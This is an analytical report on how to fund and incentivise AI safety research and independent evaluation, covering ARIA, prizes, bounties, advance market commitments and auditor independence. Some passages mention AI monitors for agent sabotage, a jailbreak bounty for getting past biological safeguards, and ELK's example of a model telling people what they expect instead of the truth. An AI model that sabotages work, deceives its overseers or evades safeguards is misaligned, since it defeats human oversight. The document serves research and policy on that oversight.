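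The £18 million stayed in the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, said ARIA had moved the money to the software tools to widen their scope and speed up the work. Her second reason for the change of direction was that she thought timely international agreement had become less likely. The original programme had hoped to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through systems that check its safety.

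ARIA stopped the machine learning work because AI progress elsewhere changed its expectations, not because a team had failed a milestone. It could have learned of this progress without paying anyone to write a proposal. But because ARIA had divided the work into stages, it hadn't yet committed the £18 million when its expectations changed. If it had chosen a team at the beginning of 2025, it would have had to break up a new organisation or keep funding work it no longer thought useful.

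Applicants bore much of the cost of this flexibility. A full application was 30 to 50 pages long and required conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA had paid a handful of teams to prepare one, but anyone else could apply at their own expense. A funder that may cancel a call for reasons unrelated to the applications could waste less of applicants' time and money by asking for less detail until it is sure it wants to make an award.

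Nobody can yet tell whether cancelling the award was right. ARIA saved two years of duplicated effort if general-purpose AI soon does everything the new organisation would have worked on, but if a gap remains, the field will have lost those two years.

The programme's newer funding has shorter stages. ARIA says that teams building secure software will work in eight-week cycles, and that a separate team will attack each finished system to look for faults. The agency reviews applications every quarter and may fund none. Eight weeks may be enough to build and attack a software component, but it is too short to judge a new mathematical theory, so Ammann describes the work on tools as a set of long-term bets.

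### Rewarding a test or a favourable result

A milestone can require researchers to complete an agreed procedure or to obtain a particular result. In a project on monitoring AI systems, a milestone of the first kind might be to plant 20 acts of sabotage, run the monitor and report how many it caught. With the second kind, the funder might pay only if the monitor caught at least 19.

The second target rewards luck and selective reporting, even though it seems stricter. A monitor that misses one act of sabotage in ten would still have about a 39 per cent chance of catching at least 19 out of 20. If the team could run the test three times with new cases and report only the best score, its chance of being paid would rise to about 77 per cent. The team could also plant acts that are easier to detect. The funder would then believe the monitor is better than it is, which in safety research may be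 worse than having no result.

Procedural milestones therefore suit research whose answer is unknown better. The team earns the same payment whether the monitor works or fails, as long as it runs the full test and reports every score. But a team can follow each step without investigating anything strange it notices. The right procedure may also change as the team learns more, so someone at the funder needs the authority and knowledge to revise it, as ARPA-E's directors do.

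Even when the current stage is fully paid, researchers have a reason to hide a disappointing result if they expect it to end the project before the next tranche. A funder can weaken that reason by guaranteeing a final payment, which partly restored exploration in the lemonade-stand experiment. The funder can also treat a well-documented failure as a reason to fund the team's next question.

Paying for a favourable result works better when everyone already knows what counts as success and someone else can check it. ARIA's tools, for example, help AI write software together with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. A small, trusted program then checks the proof. Dalrymple argues that this check is much harder to cheat than an ordinary test, because the proof must hold in every case, not only those a tester thought of.

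Even then, a funder has to be careful about what it pays a team to prove. Ammann points out that relying on a proof means trusting its specification and assumptions, which people must still check. A team paid for each proof could choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. For instance, it could prove that a firewall blocks one kind of attack when the real danger comes from another. The funder would need to agree on the specification before the work starts, or pay someone outside the team to review it.

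## Can prizes, bounties and purchase commitments buy safety research?

A funder that can describe in advance exactly what result it wants can use pull funding, such as prizes, bounties for finding faults, and promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. The funder doesn't have to choose a team or guess which approach will work, because anyone can try to earn the payment.

### Who can afford to compete

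A team has a reason to enter a contest if the prize multiplied by its chance of winning exceeds its costs. Suppose a safety project costs £60,000, the prize is £300,000 and a team has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Entering would then bring in £90,000 on average, which is £30,000 more than the project costs.

But the team has to pay for six months of work before it knows whether it has won. The table shows three teams with the same chance of winning and no other spare income.

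| Savings | Can the team finish? | Savings left if it loses |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | No, its money runs out after five months | None |
| £80,000 | Yes | £20,000 |
| £2 million | Yes | £1.94 million |

The first team can't enter even if it is the best. A 50 per cent chance of winning would raise its average gain to £90,000, but it would still run out of money a month too early. The second team can enter but has a 70 per cent chance of losing three quarters of its savings.

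Borrowing is difficult because the team can repay only if it wins. A lender who advanced the £60,000 and put the chance of winning at 30 per cent would need £200,000 of the prize to break even, before any interest. If the lender couldn't judge the research and put the chance at 15 per cent, it would need £400,000, which is more than the whole prize.

Each extra competitor also lowers everyone else's chances. If five equally good teams compete for a £300,000 prize and one is sure to win, each can expect to win £60,000 on average, which only covers its costs. Together they spend £300,000, which is worthwhile if they try five different ideas but mostly wasted if they all try the same one.

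### Two prizes for safety research

A small prize for an idea largely avoids the financing problem. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge" (*Prizes for ELK proposals*). The term means getting a model to answer plain questions honestly when it knows the answer. In ARC's example, a model that predicts what a video will show might correctly predict that someone will tamper with the camera. But if it has learned to give the answers people expect, it may describe only what a person watching the video would believe.

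ARC had already published a list of counterexamples, or situations in which known training methods would fail. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it survived all of them. The largest prizes were for promising ideas that ARC hadn't considered. ARC awarded the money at its own discretion and warned that the "rules of the game" weren't fully precise. It could also publish new counterexamples during the contest, which later entries had to survive. To make up for this, it offered to read rough outlines and tell people whether they were on the right track.

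The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It paid out $274,000 in total, or about $1,400 per proposal received. Nobody won $50,000. Entering could take little time; one researcher spent about five hours studying the problem and another hour drafting a proposal.

The contest seems to have done more to attract people than to solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had said that a major purpose was to help newcomers understand its research well enough to contribute. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that Jacob Hilton won $10,000 and shared another $5,000. He now works at ARC and helped organise its latest contest, though he might have joined without the prize. ARC has since described its earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to its research plans.

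The Inverse Scaling Prize sought tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which Open Philanthropy funded and which offered ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. Entrants had to explain why their task mattered and support their ideas with at least 300 test questions and results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. OpenAI gave participants credits for using its models.

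One winning task added the word "not" to ordinary questions. Asked what a beagle is not, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options, small models answered almost at random, while many larger ones tended to choose "dog".

The judging was more demanding than ARC's. Entrants might have chosen questions that happened to confuse GPT-3, so the organisers also ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. They paid people to answer a sample of questions from the winning tasks, to check the answers marked as correct. First-round entrants received reviewers' comments and could improve their work for the second round.

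The contest attracted 99 submissions, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each. The total payout was $55,000 out of a possible $250,000, or about $560 per submission. The organisers awarded no second or grand prizes, mainly because many tasks didn't show convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world. This saved the funder money, but entrants who had counted on a chance of winning the larger prizes earned much less than the advertised sums suggested.

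Other researchers soon used the winning tasks and found that larger models did not always do worse on them. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested a Google model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with model size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again, though the largest model often did no better than the smallest. Adding one worked example to the question ended the decline on the four tasks where it had been steady.

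Later, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) examined whether models do worse when they reason for longer before answering. The prize tasks showed little of this effect, so the researchers wrote new ones. The prize bought useful test questions and a research topic that outlasted them, but not a stable list of things that large models do badly. It is unclear from either contest how much of this work people would have done without a prize.

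### Bounties for getting past safeguards

A bounty pays outsiders for each qualifying fault they find. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single input that gets a model to answer every question in a fixed biological safety test despite its safeguards. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success. It doubled the full reward from $25,000 in July 2026, when it made the temporary programme permanent.

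Applicants to OpenAI's bio bounty programme give their affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions, only the first person to pass all five could win the full reward, and the agreement covered all findings. For an earlier model, OpenAI (2025) set ten questions and offered a second reward of $10,000 to the first team that passed them with several inputs instead of one.

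OpenAI's July announcement doesn't report how many people took part in the earlier programme, whether anyone won or why the reward doubled. OpenAI can reasonably withhold a working method of getting dangerous biological information, but it could publish the number of participants and successes without revealing any method.

Bounties are good for finding faults. The developer can fix each fault it pays for, and it doesn't have to pay for searches that find nothing. But if nobody claims the reward, the model may be safe or the search may have been weak. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a fault of the kind the bounty covers. If testers would find such a fault 80 per cent of the time, finding none lowers the chance that it exists to 17 per cent. If they would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 47 per cent. An outsider can't tell which case applies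 without knowing how many people searched, how skilled they were and how long they spent.

Better safeguards can also discourage people from testing them. If a serious attempt costs a tester $10,000 in time, a $50,000 reward is worth pursuing only with at least a 20 per cent chance of success. If better safeguards cut that chance to 5 per cent, the reward would have to rise to $200,000. Yin and colleagues found the same difficulty in paying people to review an AI system that is nearly always right. An unclaimed reward may therefore mean that skilled testers decided it was too small.

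Bounties also cover only the faults the developer has specified. A biological test with five questions gives little information about cyberattacks or a model that sabotages its user's work. A bounty can supplement an evaluation, but the developer still needs someone to search the areas where a reward is unlikely and report what they covered. That person should not earn more for finding more failures, because others rely on their overall judgement.

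### Promising to buy a vaccine

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy or subsidise a product if someone develops it to an agreed standard. It is meant to solve the hold-up problem. Suppose a company must spend $100 million on a factory to make 50 million doses of a vaccine, and each dose then costs $1 to produce. It needs $3 a dose to break even. But once the factory exists, the company is better off selling at $1.50 than not selling at all, so a powerful buyer can insist on that price, and the company would lose $75 million. A company that foresees this will build a smaller factory or none.

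*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the first large trial of such a commitment. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. The planners expected a need for 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised a share of that supply could earn the same share of the fund. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million, on top of the price.

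Linking the subsidy to promised supply gave suppliers more reason to build large factories. If the donors had instead added a fixed sum to each dose, a single supplier with a small factory could eventually have collected the whole fund, and a larger factory would only have let it collect the money sooner.

By 2018 the vaccine had reached nearly half of the target children in the eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues report estimates that the vaccines saved about 700,000 lives. The vaccine was clearly worth buying, but it is much less certain that the commitment sped up its supply. When the donors made their pledge, a version for rich countries was already on sale and versions for developing countries were in late-stage trials, so companies might have supplied them anyway.

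The researchers estimated the effect of the advance commitment by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with a rotavirus vaccine that Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, bought over a similar period without one. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer babies would have received it.

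The comparison covers only two vaccines, which also differed in their manufacturers and production problems. All three researchers had helped to design the commitment, and they admit that they "lack a valid counterfactual". *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of independent reviews of their paper, recommends further checks on the estimates. The researchers reply that the vaccine saves lives so cheaply that the commitment was worthwhile if there was even a small chance it sped up adoption.

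Critics also argued that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying when the price fell to $2.90. But they calculate that offering $3.50 was still better than offering $2 if there was even a 4 per cent chance that the companies would refuse the lower price. That 4 per cent threshold depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings.

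### What would a commitment for AI safety pay for?

Governments and AI companies could make a similar promise for a safety tool. For example, they could set aside $20 million to buy a system that monitors AI agents for sabotage. The system might have to catch 95 per cent of the harmful acts that an independent team plants, while raising false alarms on no more than 1 per cent of ordinary actions. Each company that used it could pay part of the price, as countries did in the vaccine programme. Kremer and colleagues argue that such payments guard against spending on products that meet the technical standard but that nobody wants.

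Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) found in a later theoretical paper, *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. The pneumococcal vaccine was nearly finished, so the commitment mainly had to persuade companies to build factories. Extra copies of a software monitor cost little, so a commitment for AI safety would mostly have to pay for the invention, and the pneumococcal commitment hardly tested whether that works.

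The main obstacle is specifying the result in advance. Vaccine buyers knew which strains of the bacterium the vaccine had to cover. An AI monitor that passes a test written in 2026 may fail on the models of 2028, or miss a kind of sabotage that the test didn't include. The Inverse Scaling Prize had a simpler target, tasks on which larger models do worse, but the trend reversed on many of the winning tasks when an even larger model was tested.

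The newest contest from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a precise target that is far from ARC's final goal. ARC eventually wants to know whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations that ordinary testing might miss. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* instead asks entrants to calculate the average output of small networks with random, untrained settings. A computer can score the answers, and the organisers rank the final entries on networks that entrants haven't seen. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, lists $80,000 in prizes for the best scores in the final round.

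The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC wants methods that improve its understanding, and is less interested in high scores that come from fine-tuned numbers or code nobody can interpret. It reserves $20,000 in the final round for the idea it considers most valuable. Although the task is narrow, ARC warns that entrants could cheat the program that counts how much computing they use.

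Judges can reward qualities that a score would miss, but entrants then have to trust them. In the example at the start of this section, a team with a 30 per cent chance of winning £300,000 expected £90,000. If it thinks the judges would reject a successful project four times in ten, its expected winnings fall to £54,000, which is less than the £60,000 cost, so the team stays out.

Retroactive funding needs no specification, because the funder rewards researchers after their work has proved useful. ARC did this on a small scale in 2022, paying four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before its contest. But a reward encourages new work only if researchers expect it, and retroactive funding gives them even less assurance of payment than a contest with vague rules. Funders may also reward research that became well known and overlook a careful study that stopped others from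 wasting years on a bad idea.

A team still needs money to live on until the reward arrives. An investor could advance it in return for a share of any later payment, but would have to judge both the research and what the future funder will want to reward. Kremer and colleagues recommend pull funding as a supplement to ordinary research grants, and one later supplier of the pneumococcal vaccine, the Serum Institute of India, also had substantial grant support. In the earlier example, a £30,000 grant would let the team with £50,000 finish its project and still have £20,000 if it lost. The funder would again have to decide which teams deserve a grant, but would risk only half the full cost of each project.

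## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

An evaluator that depends on a developer for work may lose that client by reporting bad news. The best test of how much this matters comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor.

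Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed these terms for about half of 473 factories in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was enough to cover proper testing. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, which the researchers call back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

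Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Under the new terms, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of terms at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

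The factories also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest ones cut it most.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes were responsible for the results, because no group of factories received only one of them. Random assignment stopped auditors from winning repeat business by being lenient. The fixed fee stopped them from competing on price and then skipping tests to save money. Back-checks made it risky to report false readings, and the bonus paid auditors for accuracy. The bonus started a year after the other changes, but its effect can't be isolated because auditors had also had that year to learn how the back-checks worked. A reform that copied only the central pool might achieve much less, since an auditor who receives a fixed fee and faces no checks has little reason to visit the factory.

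AI evaluation lacks two features of the Gujarat system. A second engineer can hold a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar number, but two competent teams may test the same AI model in different ways and reach different conclusions. Planted faults are the nearest equivalent to a back-check. The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory, so an honest report gave the owner a strong reason to pollute less, whereas an honest report on an AI model may have no such consequence.

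### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings by subscription. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For the few years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

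*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was limited to bonds with weaker credit or higher expected fees, where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer. If S&P had decided that its old standards were too harsh, all its ratings should have risen. The comparison shows that S&P's ratings became more generous, but it doesn't show whether they became less accurate.

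More competition between rating agencies doesn't necessarily improve ratings when issuers pay for them. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting defaults. But Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more informative once Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began to rate the same companies. A competitor that issuers don't pay can apparently embarrass an agency that is too lenient with them.

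*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the "issuer-pays" model, in which the issuer of a security pays the agency that rates it, failed before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and risky mortgage securities ended up with ratings meant for the safest debts.

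This kind of shopping can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each competent evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. A developer that hires one evaluator and publishes whatever the evaluator finds has a 30 per cent chance of a clean report. If it hires three and publishes only the best report, the chance rises to 66 per cent, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent.

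### Who tests AI models now

Most of the tests that AI developers report are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, published in 2026, tried to trace every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and known risks. Of the 519 it could trace, 68 per cent were internal. That leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per system card. The same few evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to test.

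These figures count tests but don't measure their depth. A standard quiz and a month of investigation each count once. The study could also include only disclosed evaluators and funders. Internal testing can also be thorough, since a developer's staff have the best access to its models, but readers have to trust the developer's choice of what to test and report.

Money for outside evaluators comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. An evaluator that refuses developers' money may therefore depend on one or two foundations. A foundation has no model to sell, so it has less reason to want a favourable result. But if it loses interest in a risk, there may be nobody else willing to pay evaluators to test for it.

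### METR's rules on money

METR, a Californian nonprofit, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It does not accept compensation for assessing risks at AI companies, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Its donors include foundations, private individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

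METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI developers' staff. It used to accept them within limits, such as barring senior decision-makers from giving and keeping employees' donations below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, so an employee can't ask a charitable fund to send the money instead. METR therefore can't benefit directly from the billions of dollars that Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged to charity.

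A rule about employees' donations doesn't remove every financial link, because it doesn't cover investors. METR's funders include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and donors behind both have invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also invested. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Giving money doesn't by itself let these donors control METR's findings, and several of them fund a wide range of safety groups.

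METR also accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its tests, research and engineering. If an evaluator raises $10 million a year in donations and uses $2 million worth of free computing, a developer that supplies half of that computing could take away about 8 per cent of the evaluator's resources without ever having paid it a fee.

### Access has only one supplier

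A developer can influence an evaluator it has never paid. An evaluator can replace lost funding by finding another donor, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, its training records or the staff who built it. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited what evaluators could see and given them very little time.

Suppose an evaluator plans to assess one developer's models for the next four years. If publishing a harsh report raises the chance of losing access by 25 percentage points, the evaluator loses, on average, one year's work on those models. It may decide that softening the wording is worth it to keep its access, and its donors would see no suspicious payment.

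METR acknowledged early on that it depended on companies for access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* said that companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments. Whether it would become an auditor depended partly on whether the companies wanted to work with it. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review confidential evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence was used. This gave METR much more to examine, but let the companies influence how much of the evidence readers saw.

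Access also depends on employees being willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three staff members for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was committed to working with outside assessors. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator learns less if employees think answering its questions could get them fired.

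### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff directly. They could therefore check whether a company keeps its safety promises, which tests of a finished model can't show.

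The companies soon disagreed with evaluators about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets or that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek the right to approve whole reports.

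On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model designs remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

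These terms apply only to the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions.

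The table shows how much the terms differed in October 2026. It includes the White House accord, a voluntary September 2026 agreement in which large AI companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's consent | METR, from its own funds | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
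| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Contracts not yet final | Assessors, subject to redactions by OpenAI |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open | Left open |

In all four cases, the company being evaluated still chooses its evaluator. Even METR's strong right to publish covers only what Anthropic lets it see, and depends on an agreement that Anthropic made voluntarily. The terms would make interference harder to hide, though, because if Anthropic redacted an important finding, METR could say so publicly.

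### Accenture's two roles

The agreement with Accenture, a large consulting company, puts more of the evaluator's income at stake. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and Anthropic will pay for this directly. Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers.

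But Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint group to help businesses use Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture can earn money when its clients adopt Claude, and a critical safety report might put them off. This conflict of interest would remain even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

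On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies, and evaluators' pay should not depend on their findings. Accenture's work with Claude seems hard to reconcile with the second condition.

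The third condition is easy to meet but weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't cover future contracts. Suppose an evaluator meets it by receiving the same fee whatever it finds, and makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer. If a favourable report gives it an 80 per cent chance of another contract and a critical one gives it 40 per cent, criticism costs it $80,000 in expected profit the next year.

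An evaluator can have even more money at risk if it also sells other services to the developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which was also paying it millions in consulting fees. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors in the United States from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar rule for AI evaluators, under which they could not sell a developer advice on fixing the problems they found.

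### What the new laws require

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" from frontier companies. But if a developer pays for its own audit, the auditor isn't fully independent of it financially, so the phrase might mean only that the auditor owns no shares in the developer and doesn't rely on it for too much of its income.

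California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813 lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations, which must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, who must join it by 2029. Designation might help a developer tell a serious evaluator from a careless one, but the developer could still choose the most lenient one designated.

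| Law | Who selects the auditor | Is an audit compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No designating authority named; auditors must meet the law's conditions | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state designates evaluators; developers may use them | No |
| California AB 1405 | The state keeps a register of auditors | No |

Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of these laws lists no fund to pay auditors, no office to assign them and no right for them to publish their findings. Unless other rules provide these, the developer will choose and pay the auditor and negotiate what the public sees, much as it does today.

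Some proposals could make a lenient evaluator more valuable to a developer. Under Connecticut's pilot programme for IVOs, companies that pass an assessment can use that as evidence when defending themselves in civil lawsuits. A discussion draft in the US Congress would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct. This could persuade more groups to become evaluators, but it would remove one of the penalties for careless work. Both measures therefore depend heavily on someone checking the evaluators.

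### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking both the choice of evaluator and the payment away from developers. They work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which might benefit from the plan, but they set it out in enough detail to examine:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay into a fund in advance. Fees depend on how much evaluation each company's systems are likely to need.
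2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified for which kinds of work. An expert on AI tutors in schools, for example, would not automatically qualify to test a model's hacking skills.
3. Qualified evaluators bid by submitting a plan that names the system, the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A committee rejects inadequate plans and compares prices only among the rest. If several evaluators are suitable, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
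5. The company can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a skill, but can't choose a replacement.
6. The fund pays in stages, after the evaluator has collected the data, delivered evidence that others can inspect and submitted its final report.

Payment depends on whether certified people did the work and whether they followed the plan or explained any changes. If the fee were $1 million, an evaluator might receive $300,000 after each of the first two stages and $400,000 after the third. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable conclusion or a long list of failures. The fund's administrator would not need to see the findings.

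An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. It would still earn its full fee, so it would have no reason to guess, and a developer could not get a passing result by withholding information. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

An evaluator paid for following a plan could complete every step and still ignore a strange result, which is also the weakness of procedural milestones. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have the oversight body inspect a mixture of random, high-risk and disputed evaluations, and use the results when assigning later work. They would also set aside money to repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the repeats. These checks resemble the back-checks in Gujarat. However, the proposal has no bonus for accuracy, so a careful evaluator would benefit mainly by being assigned more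 work later.

Koivula and Tlaie's version of the fund is simpler and relies on the companies' cooperation. They suggest that each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Using capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company in 2025, they calculate contributions of roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to the average fee for auditing a large US company's accounts. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

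They would also replace an assessor after it had worked with the same company for a set period, as listed companies in the United Kingdom must do with their financial auditors. Rotation limits how much future income an assessor can lose by annoying one company. It also gives a new assessor the chance to find what the previous one missed, and expecting that check may make assessors more careful.

### Cost, capture and scarce experts

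The cost looks small compared with what AI companies spend. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including equipment and overheads, $10 million would pay for 20 people, more than three times the size of METR's team at Anthropic. A fund that also had to buy the computing power evaluators now receive free could hire fewer people. The amount Anthropic plans to invest in evaluation capacity alongside Accenture works out at $200 million or more a year, at least four times the levy on a company with $100 billion of capital spending.

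Capital spending may be a poor basis for a levy, though. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending, so it would pay little while training models as powerful as its rivals'. The cloud company would pay the levy on data centres that it also uses for other things. A levy on all spending on AI computing power, owned or rented, would be fairer but harder to check.

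Companies could still influence a pooled fund. If five companies each paid a fifth of a voluntary fund, any one of them could threaten to cut the fund's budget by 20 per cent. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund, and cite as a precedent the Forum's AI Safety Fund, which was originally managed independently. But the Forum has since taken that fund over, which shows that a fund companies set up voluntarily can lose its independence even if nobody planned it.

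A legal duty to pay would reduce this risk. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Listed companies must pay it a fee, and the government's financial regulator approves its budget. By contrast, Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board needs more money from Meta to keep operating.

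Whoever appoints a compulsory fund's committee could favour evaluators who share their politics or their view of which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues worry that laws already focus too narrowly on catastrophes and neglect everyday harm, while other people might want the fund to spend everything on preventing catastrophes. A single fund could spread one side's priorities across the whole industry. Separate accounts for different kinds of risk, each with a guaranteed minimum, would make that harder.

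The shortage of qualified evaluators may be the hardest problem. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because many auditors could measure emissions from the same chimney. If only two groups can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge and one is too lenient, random assignment still gives the developer a 50 per cent chance of getting it. Evaluators and developers' staff also often know one another and think about risk in similar ways, so a fund could send a different team and get much the same judgement.

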